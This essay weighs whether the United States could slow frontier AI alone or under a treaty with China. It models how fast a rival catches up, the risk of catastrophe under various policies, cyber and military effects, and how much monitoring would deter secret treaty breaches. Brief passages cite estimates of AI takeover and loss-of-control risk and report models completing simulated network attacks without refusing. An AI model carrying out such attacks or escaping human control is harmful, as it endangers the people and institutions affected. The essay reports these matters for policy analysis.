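| Battleships | Yes, though builders could understate weight | Five navies | Work for shipyards | No; a ship took about four years to build |
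| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | States and their laboratories | Facilities overlap with medicine and farming | Perhaps, in a war |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | Two states | Very little | No |
| CFC-11 | Only as gas in the air, afterwards | Many small factories | Modest, with substitutes on sale | No |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, yes; what the chips are computing, no | A few dozen organisations | Enormous | Perhaps, if AI speeds up its own development |

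Frontier AI has few developers to supervise. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the United States and China, compared with some 50,000 exporters that Washington tried to steer with tariffs. A government can summon two dozen chief executives, which makes their laboratories much easier to supervise than the small foam factories in Shandong were.

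AI's commercial value makes it harder to restrain than anything else in the table. Giving up intermediate-range missiles took a weapon from armies without depriving any industry of its main source of growth. The Montreal Protocol restricted a profitable trade, but it worked largely because manufacturers could sell substitutes, and nobody sells a substitute for a more capable AI model. A slowdown that let companies keep selling their existing models would be easier for them to bear than a ban, though they would still give up future income.

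A large data centre is about as easy to find as a shipyard, but it is hard to tell whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers, much as it is hard to tell whether a vaccine plant is also growing anthrax.

Complying states were slow to discover secret breaches of earlier agreements. Discovery took about five years for both the Italian cruiser and CFC-11. Six years passed between Russia's first missile test and the public accusation, and 17 before Moscow admitted its biological programme. Complying states could tolerate these delays because none of the breaches overturned the balance of power. In AI, a breach that stayed hidden for even one year could erase the whole American lead of three to eight months, so the limited harm from past cheating offers little reassurance.

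### How often a rival matched restraint, and how the choice of cases changes the answer

Signed treaties are a poor guide to whether China would copy an American slowdown, because a treaty exists only if the rival agreed to it. Cases in which one side acted before the other agreed are more relevant.

| First move | Rival's response |
|---|---|
| USSR halts nuclear tests, March 1958 | The US tests through the summer, then joins a mutual halt |
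| US renounces biological weapons, 1969 | The USSR signs a treaty and secretly expands its programme |
| USSR halts nuclear tests, August 1985 | The US keeps testing, and the USSR resumes after about 18 months |
| US withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | The USSR announces similar cuts eight days later |
| US and Russia halt nuclear tests by October 1992 | China tests seven more times, then stops in July 1996 |

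One of the five rivals, the Soviet Union in 1991, matched the other side's restraint promptly and, as far as anyone can tell, mostly in good faith. The country was falling apart, and both governments wanted the weapons involved secured whatever the other did. Two more rivals matched late, one after about seven months in 1958 and the other after nearly four years in the 1990s. In AI, a delay of seven months would use up most or all of the American lead, and four years would far exceed it.

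One in five is somewhat higher than the 10% chance given earlier that Beijing would copy an American slowdown without a deal, but AI's commercial value is a reason to keep the lower figure. Five cases are too few for a more precise estimate, and another author could easily pick a different five. Without 1991, the rate of prompt matching would be zero.

The same problem affects most arguments from history about AI. Supporters of a slowdown tend to cite the INF Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and opponents cite Versailles and the Soviet biological programme. Versailles is an odd choice for a question about matching and detection, because the victors imposed it on a defeated country and knew about many of the violations. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the victors lacked the will to enforce it.

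Even a complete list of treaties would give a misleading picture of how well rivals comply with limits. Governments mostly sign treaties they expect to be able to tolerate, so the list would leave out the limits they found intolerable. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The list would also miss breaches that nobody discovered. Without an anthrax leak and a defector, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for years longer.

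## What happens to the lead if only one side slows

China probably would not promptly copy an American slowdown, so a government considering one needs to know how long its lead would last. If the United States stopped advancing, a six-month lead could last about a year, because China would have less and less to learn from American work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this idea. A leader and a follower pass through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can do the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader uses half its compute for research and finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second takes three, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Gan takes the length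 of the takeoff, the risk figures, the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Most of the other inputs, such as the growth of compute, are Gan's own assumptions. The AI Futures Project's team members give median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the takeoff.

### Why a six-month lead need not vanish in six months

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by an amount *a* each month. It also gains from *diffusion*, which is progress that comes from the leader's work, through publications, copied methods, model outputs, staff or theft. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, *d*, each month. If the gap is G, then:

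follower's speed = a + d × G

When the leader halts, the follower's own research continues, but diffusion weakens as the gap closes. Call the gap on the day of the halt G0. It shrinks at the follower's speed, and solving that equation gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G0 + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(dt) = 1 + dG0/a. The fraction dG0/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt. With u standing for that ratio, the catch-up time is:

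T* = ln(1 + u) / d

Suppose both countries have been advancing by one unit a month and the leader is six units, or six months, ahead. The follower gets a fifth of its speed from its own research and the rest from diffusion. Then a is 0.2, d is 0.8/6, or about 13% a month, and u is 4. The catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. The gap closes more slowly as it shrinks, falling from 6 units to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine.

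The catch-up time exceeds the lead by a factor that depends only on u:

T* / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This gives the following catch-up times, in months, if the follower was keeping pace before the halt:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own research alone) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8 | 12 | 16 |
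| 94% | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Without diffusion, a six-month lead lasts six months, as you would expect, but with a lot of diffusion even a four-month lead could last a year.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumes that catch-up time and works the formula backward to find what share of Chinese progress would have to come from diffusion. The share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for a six-month lead, and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, makes the same assumption and gives 81% for a six-month lead.

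### A slowdown is much safer for the lead than a halt

A leader that slows without stopping keeps producing work for the follower to copy, but it also keeps advancing. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap drifts towards (v − a)/d. When v is at least a, this value is zero or more, so the follower never overtakes. When v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

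So the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could on its own. In the example above, the leader could cut its speed by up to 80%. If Chinese companies got half their progress from their own research, the leader could cut its speed by at most half.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead but lose part of its lead. If the leader in the example drops to half speed, the gap settles at 2.25 units. If it then had to stop altogether, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

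The follower also slows down, because diffusion weakens as the gap narrows. Its speed falls towards the leader's new speed. In the example, after the leader has spent a year at half speed, the follower has dropped from one unit a month to about 0.6. mtslive makes the same argument without the algebra in *America First*: if Chinese progress depends on American progress, American restraint alone might slow AI almost everywhere, with no treaty. mtslive acknowledges that nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones, and proposes measuring it.

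In Gan's full model, the leader can slow down a great deal without being overtaken. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan also assumes that speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match the follower with 1.7% (0.13 squared) of its usual research compute. That lowers the share of its total compute spent on this research from 50% to 0.86%. If the leader spends only 0.5% on this research and 25% on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 0.85%, the two draw level just as the leader finishes, in month 47, which leaves the leader no time to respond to a surprise.

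Under the square-root rule, a developer that slows moderately loses little time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper about competing companies, Gan (2026) calculates that halving the share of compute for research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only about 22. A slower developer also has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

Overtaking might not be permanent, either. Gan describes a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower carries on. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and finishes first, in month 39.6. This happens partly because a follower that has moved ahead has nobody left to copy. Gan assumes the overtaken leader can't copy the follower, though it easily could if the best Chinese models had public weights. But the recovery depends heavily on the follower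 being very weak on its own, and the leader would still spend two years in second place.

### What one-sided restraint does to the risk of catastrophe

A government might slow down alone to reduce the chance of catastrophe, which in Gan's model means a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI in either country. In the model, the danger at any moment rises with how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, and falls as safety research advances. The follower's safety research advances half as fast as the leader's. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under several policies for the leader while the follower races.

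| Leader's policy | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Total if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spend 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Keep monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

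In the first four columns, the danger ends as soon as either country finishes. The last column assumes that each country's AI stays dangerous until that country itself finishes.

During the pause, the leader moves its research compute into safety, which raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to 55%. By Gan's formulas, a year at that level cuts the danger of the leader's AI at every later stage by almost 90%. If the leader instead gives all its compute to customers during the pause, the total risk is 71%, so most of the pause's benefit comes from safety research.

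The AI Futures Project proposed versions of the two rules that backfire. One would cap the risk a company may run each month. The other would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after an AI finishes training before using it for AI research. With no foreign rival, both rules help in Gan's model. The cap lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the waiting period lowers it to 68%.

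If a rival keeps racing, both rules slow the leader at the worst time. They have little effect early in the takeoff period, when models are weak, and a large effect late, when models are strong and each month is dangerous. The follower nearly catches up in those months, helped by diffusion from a very capable leader. Two countries then have highly dangerous systems, neither has finished the takeoff, and one knows much less about safety. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13% to 47% under the ceiling and to 36% under the rule on older models. A fixed limit on research compute does better because it spreads the delay more evenly.

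The AI Futures Project, the source of Gan's risk figures, reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. It most wants to slow down late, because the danger is greater then and because very capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves out that help, since a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge however good the models are. Gan's rules also stay fixed whatever the follower does, while the AI Futures Project would relax the risk limit if China accelerated. The 97% figure is therefore a good reason to avoid a rigid rule that ignores foreign progress, but only weak evidence against a rule that responds to it.

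### How the danger is supposed to end

The drop from 80% to 29% assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Gan argues that a country's own danger might end because an AI better than any human expert, and still under control, could help make its successors safe. Ending the danger from the other country would take more, and Gan suggests a defensive intervention. In practice, the winner would have to be able to stop the rival's project or protect everyone from it. Few governments would let a rival stop their project, and nobody knows whether it is possible to protect everyone.

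Without that assumption, the pause lowers the total risk only from 99% to 94%, because the American systems become safer but the Chinese programme still runs to the end with poor safety knowledge. The total risk falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns. A government that slowed down alone would therefore have a strong reason to publish its safety research.

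The best policy also depends on whether the first finisher ends the danger. If it does, the 12-month pause does best. If both must finish, the lowest total risk in Gan's comparison is 67%, when the leader spends 0.85% of its compute on research and takes almost four years. The leader's slow progress also slows the follower, which gives the follower time to learn about safety. But the leader gives up nearly its whole lead this way, so a government cannot choose between the two policies on technical grounds alone.

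### How much depends on the inputs

The AI Futures Project supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% chance of AI taking over and that strict regulation could cut this to about 40%. Gan uses the 40% figure to set the value of a month of safety research, so the estimated benefit of a pause depends partly on a guess about how much regulation would help. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead, racing leads to catastrophe in 28% of cases, and there is far less risk for a pause to remove. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, the best one-sided pause starts in month 15 and leaves a 49% risk.

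The results about the lead rest mainly on the 81% diffusion share, which looks too high. It implies that the follower's own research is worth only what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, or 14%. Gan tests the point by giving the follower stronger research and less diffusion, while keeping it six months behind:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
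|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0%, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

By the square-root rule, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute should do research at about 0.38 of the leader's speed. That falls between the second and third rows and gives a catch-up time of about eight months. Other factors matter too, so Chinese companies may be weaker or stronger than their compute alone would indicate, but eight months fits the measured compute gap better than 12. A follower with equal compute would need less than six months, because it would have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

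China could also speed up. The AI Futures Project's earlier essay *Why America Wins* points out that China could catch up by concentrating its compute better than the United States does. At the time, DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute. If China gave a single project ten times the compute its leading developer had before, that project's own research would run about 3.2 times as fast. In the simple example with a six-month lead, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about six. An American halt would give China an obvious reason to concentrate its compute, and no estimate based on past Chinese progress accounts for that.

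The most important assumption is that diffusion fades as the gap closes. Suppose instead that Chinese companies repeat each American advance six months later, whatever the size of the gap. They would depend completely on American work, yet they would catch up six months after American companies stopped, because the last advance would reach them on the same schedule as every other. So evidence that Chinese companies copy a lot does not show that they would take a long time to catch up, unless the last part of the gap is also harder to copy than the first. That is plausible, since outsiders can train on a model's answers without learning everything that went into it, but nobody has tested it with a leader that stopped.

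### Rival estimates

The evidence for a lead of about six months is fairly good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* quotes McGuire as saying that a joint American and British government assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. McGuire adds that the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. If this is true, diffusion was an important part of K3's progress, but the accusation doesn't establish how important.

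Estimates of the catch-up time differ more. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months, and the AI Futures Project estimates about twice that. Six months is roughly what the formula gives for a six-month lead with no diffusion. Neither group derived its estimate from a measurement.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried to measure something close to it. The essay separates the lead, which it calls the backward-looking gap, from a forward-looking gap, the time China needs to reach the present American level. On Epoch AI's index, the July release of Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. By the second, China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release. The longer forward-looking gap fits Gan's main point, though part of it exists because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

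Those forecasts had China catching up between late December 2026 and March 2027, but it may have done so sooner. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 placed one point below Mythos Preview. The indexes differ, so this doesn't conclusively refute the forecasts. The forecasts also assume that American companies keep advancing, which gives Chinese companies new work to copy. If American companies actually halted, China would probably need somewhat longer to catch up.

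The nearest comparison for the risk results is Greenblatt (2025), who considers several levels of effort to prevent an AI takeover. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on making its systems safe. In Plan D, a small team does what it can with little support from its company. A table by Charbel Raphael gives a takeover risk of 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. These numbers are judgements too, and the plans differ in how much the company cares as well as in how much time it has. Like Gan's results, they suggest that spending a lead on safety could remove a large part of the risk, but their starting risk is much lower than Gan's 80%.

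If the United States halted and China did not, China would probably catch up in five to 12 months, and the best single guess is about seven. This assumes the five-month lead estimated earlier and that diffusion supplies roughly half of Chinese progress. The range has perhaps a 70% chance of being right, and if China caught up sooner, the most likely reason would be a national effort to pool its chips. Amodei's test, that democracies can slow down only within their lead, is slightly too strict for a halt, because China would probably need somewhat longer than the lead to catch up. It is much too strict for a slowdown, because on the same assumption about diffusion, American companies could move at half their present speed indefinitely and stay ahead, though with a smaller lead.

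## When a smaller lead becomes a strategic disadvantage

A slowdown by American companies alone could cut the United States' lead over China from about five months to two or three. The smaller lead would expose the United States only if China could use the lost months to do something that American defences could not handle in time. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether China could do this, although people often treat a higher score as power.

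In July, for example, Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking ability on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On average, the best models used 20 of the flaws to run their own code on the target, which is the worst an attacker can do with such a flaw. K3 did not manage this with any of them. A government that judged K3 by its scores on the popular benchmarks would have greatly overestimated what Chinese hackers could do with it.

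Four questions make a better test of whether a rival's progress matters:

- Which capability has the rival gained?
- Who can use it? It could be a few specialists, a whole army or anybody who can download a file.
- How soon can they use it, and how long would the other side need to respond?
- Which defence would it have to defeat?

### Cyber operations

A lead of a few months matters most in hacking, because attackers can use a new model the day it becomes available. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Its Project Glasswing offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Some experts doubted Anthropic's account. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the announcement a marketing stunt.

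In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The estimate comes from an index of about fifteen benchmarks. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and most of the benchmarks test the second step. Defenders therefore had about seven months less warning than they could reasonably have expected, though this figure doesn't measure the lead over China.

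The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but they also spent far more on the search. In curl, heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A simple sum shows what a shorter gap would do:

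months of exposure = months needed to repair − months of lead

Suppose organisations need six months to find their flaws, fix them and install the fixes. They would be exposed for one month with a five-month lead and for four months with a two-month lead. If they could do the work in six weeks, either lead would be enough. Faster repair can therefore replace some of the lead, but only for organisations that have access to the best closed models and use them.

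The sum also shows why being overtaken would be much worse than losing part of the lead. If American companies stopped, defenders could keep repairing every flaw that existing American models can find while Chinese companies caught up. Once a Chinese model was better, the lead in the sum would become negative, and that model would find flaws that no American defender had seen.

Chinese progress since July has been fast. Moonshot runs its own test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results in October:

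| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot removed the cyberattack material to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while three months of other improvements added almost 48. If Moonshot kept the stronger version, Chinese agencies may have a better hacking model than the one the public can download.

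On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirmed the trend on simulated corporate networks. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is a modest improvement on Mythos Preview and also has restricted access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small network Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Those are too few successes to tell which model is better. The article also reports that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 and that the model never refused. So a model that was free to download in November had about the same hacking ability as one Anthropic had restricted in June.

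The United States still had a lead, because two newer OpenAI models could break into AISI's hardest network and neither of these models could. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and AISI warned that the results may not apply to a well-defended network. Neither point offers much reassurance to a hospital running old software, which is exposed to a $42 attack whether or not an American company has a better model in private. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the response society needs depends on a model's absolute ability and the trend, whatever its rank.

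### Military use

Armed forces do not fight with the best model in a laboratory. They have to buy a system, connect it to secret networks, test it, train people to use it and change how units operate. The months this takes matter as much as the model lead:

lead in the field = model lead − (American fielding delay − Chinese fielding delay)

Suppose that American models are five months ahead of Chinese ones, but American forces use models 18 months after release and Chinese forces use theirs after 12. The Chinese forces would then be using AI that is one month more advanced. If the United States cut its own delay to 12 months, it would gain six months, more than its entire model lead. These delays are invented, and neither government publishes real ones, but a civilian benchmark cannot show which army has the better AI because it doesn't measure how long each army takes to put new models into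 use.

Armies also use old models. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama 13B, which Meta had released in February 2023. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall counts China's military use of American open models among the reasons to worry about competition. The example fits his concern, but it also suggests that a lack of access to the newest model was not holding those researchers back.

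Defence analysts disagree about how much technological superiority the United States can expect, with or without a slowdown. Scharre (2026) argues that the country will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because cheap drones and widely available AI let smaller states and armed groups fight far more effectively than their size would suggest. He describes the conflict with Iran as the first example of this. If he is right, a few months' advantage in frontier models does less to protect American forces than their ability to produce cheap weapons in large numbers and defend against them. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from the American research organisation RAND, similarly lists governance, talent, data and compute among the factors that determine military competitiveness.

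A smaller lead would matter sooner in work that needs only new software, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations or updating the programs in drones that an army already owns. It would matter much later in work that needs new hardware. Disarming a nuclear rival would be the hardest case, because the attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers and stop whatever survived. That would take sensors and interceptors as well as a capable model, and a two-month lead in AI would not be long enough to build them.

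### Markets, standards and open-weight models

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China trains models with the help of American ones and then releases them openly to damage the economics of American companies. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for a single company in American stock market history. But Nvidia's shares recovered within months. Microsoft and Amazon soon offered R1 to their customers, so American cloud companies earned money from a Chinese model.

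Price gives Chinese models a more lasting advantage. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost 28 cents. A company in Jakarta or Nairobi that needs an assistant for routine work has good reason to take the cheaper model, even if that model is six months behind. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions.

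This spread gives China some influence. Local engineers learn to work with Chinese models, local companies build tools around them, and the models' answers may reflect Beijing's view of subjects such as Taiwan. Dodge and Hochberg also see the World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to set the rules for everyone else. But customers can still switch between most models fairly easily because many services accept requests in the same format, so market share is less durable than it was for telephone networks.

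This process has gone on while American companies raced, so an American slowdown would not start it. The slowdown's effect would depend on the rule. A limit on research compute could help sales for a while, because companies would have more chips for customers and could charge less. But slower progress might frighten investors. If they stopped paying for new data centres, the United States could lose part of its large advantage in compute, which would be worse than losing two months of its lead in models.

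RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) used simulations to examine when such losses would compound. In one group of simulations, copying and slow investment erode an early lead and the countries converge. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. Even without AI improving itself, a leader can create this feedback by learning from how customers use its products and building better ones, or by putting its profits into infrastructure that its rival can't afford. The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions, so they show that both outcomes are possible without establishing which is likely. They also suggest that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If the United States fell behind, it should therefore respond before China turns a technical lead into an industrial one.

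### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The argument that every month of lead matters depends on AI speeding up AI research. In Gan's model, the leader covers half the distance in the last three months of the takeoff period, so a rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. At the start of the period, a three-month lead would amount to less than a tenth of the distance. On this view, giving up some of the lead would matter little early in the period but could be decisive near the end.

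Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy around this possibility. They argue that destabilising advances in AI could break the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Dodge and Hochberg, whose argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff, also think that leading in AI will be essential to being a great power, and that slowing everyone while China tries to speed up would help China.

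Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the main reply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still pass clinical trials that take years. They also doubt that AI research will speed up as smoothly as some forecasts assume, because AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Newer models have appeared since then, and the team plans to repeat the test.

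Several defence studies support them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a clear finish line. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) cites economic modelling in which human-level AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. Supporters of the opposite view could also use this figure, but a rival six months behind would join the boom long before it ended.

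The reply is strongest for the economy and most military uses, where somebody has to reorganise a factory or retrain a brigade, and weakest for hacking. A new exploit can be used without anything like a clinical trial, and Kimi's rise from 33% to 81% in three months required no institutional change. The reply would also be much weaker if a leader used AI research to build something that directly disabled its rival's computers.

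A lead of six months or less would be decisive only if three conditions held. AI research would have to keep accelerating until the leader was far ahead. The leader would have to turn that advantage into usable power before its rival reached the same point. The rival's defences, including its nuclear weapons, would have to fail. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the combined chance is 10%. These numbers are judgements, and somebody who put each at 80% would get 51%. Even 10% is a serious danger for a government to accept, though this estimate leaves out the leader's need to control its own system.

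The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive can be dangerous even if it is wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which participants had to respond to news of human-level AI. Those who thought it gave the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to skip its usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race based on this belief is itself a serious threat to American security. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's new weapons, so that it could survive a period in second place, but it does not propose slowing down.

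### The dangers of refusing to slow down

A state that keeps racing can lose ground through its own accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compare the benefits of AI minus the losses from failures, and that a country that adopts AI later but manages it better can overtake the pioneer. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first loses 40 of that to breakdowns and misuse. The second starts a year later and loses only 10. After t years the first has gained 60t and the second 90(t − 1), so they are level after three years and the second is ahead from then on. The example assumes that each country's failures harm only itself. If the first country's faulty systems damage infrastructure abroad, the second bears some of the losses too.

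Racing also makes the newest model more valuable to steal. A stolen copy would erase the lead overnight, although a thief with few chips could run fewer copies of it. A rival may also be able to use the model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code product to carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. About four of the intrusions succeeded, according to Dodge and Hochberg. American companies were ahead in coding agents, and that lead helped the attackers. Tighter security and limits on access would address these dangers more directly than slower development, but a company in a race has little time to put them in place.

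Finally, a rival that expects to lose everything might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and offer as a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a peace that depends on great powers threatening to attack each other, and argues for mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

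Whether an attack is likely depends on how suddenly AI pays off. According to SLDinfo, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if the benefits arrive gradually, because it would lose more from a war than from staying somewhat behind; if they arrive abruptly and decisively, it has to strike before it is too late or accept permanent inferiority. This is a problem for anyone who opposes a slowdown because a short lead would be decisive. The more that argument convinces Washington, the more reason Beijing has to stop an American project by force while it still can. The United States would face the same temptation if it slowed down and saw China about to finish first.

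## Whether a secret breach would be caught in time

If China signed a treaty to pause frontier AI, the United States would worry most about a *secret advance*, meaning hidden capability work by a state that has agreed to stop it. The complying state would have to find the hidden work, decide what to do and restart its own programme before its rival caught up. The time it has to do this is the *response window*.

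Gan gives a test for a leader that has paused while the follower cheats:

detection time + restart time < follower's catch-up time

A follower that secretly breaks the pause would catch up as quickly as if the leader had openly chosen to pause alone. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and American companies need two to restart, inspectors have ten months to find the breach. The leader also keeps its lead if the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up.

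Before switching its chips back on, a government must trust its evidence of a breach and agree on a response. Washington took six years to publicly accuse Russia over its banned missile. China would probably need seven months to catch up, so a delay one-tenth as long would give it enough time.

### The chance of detection that deters cheating

Gan treats the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. The payoffs are the same for both.

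| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race to develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breach is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaches.

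This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a cheat might get only 1.0, because a rival that finds out in time restarts and the race resumes. If p is the chance of detection within the response window, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), while honesty is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying when:

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

A treaty can deter secret breaches even if inspectors would not catch every one. In this example, a detection chance of about one in three is enough to deter a government that knows the odds. But 68% of attempted breaches would still succeed, so a government that misjudged the odds could do great damage. The required chance of detection also rises with the value of an unanswered breach, and would be 70% if that value were 6 instead of 3.2.

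Nuclear inspectors aim for a higher chance of detection than 32%. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the international target at about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material. A complying state might reasonably want the same protection against AI breaches, though it would have to pay for it.

### What monitoring costs, and the minimum window

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month it would expose a breach in progress. Discoveries come at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w has to be 0.383. With a 12-month window, m is 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

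Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that maximum gives 6.89 months, the shortest window in which monitoring that the countries would pay for still deters cheating. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the 1.5 gained by pausing, and both countries would rather race.

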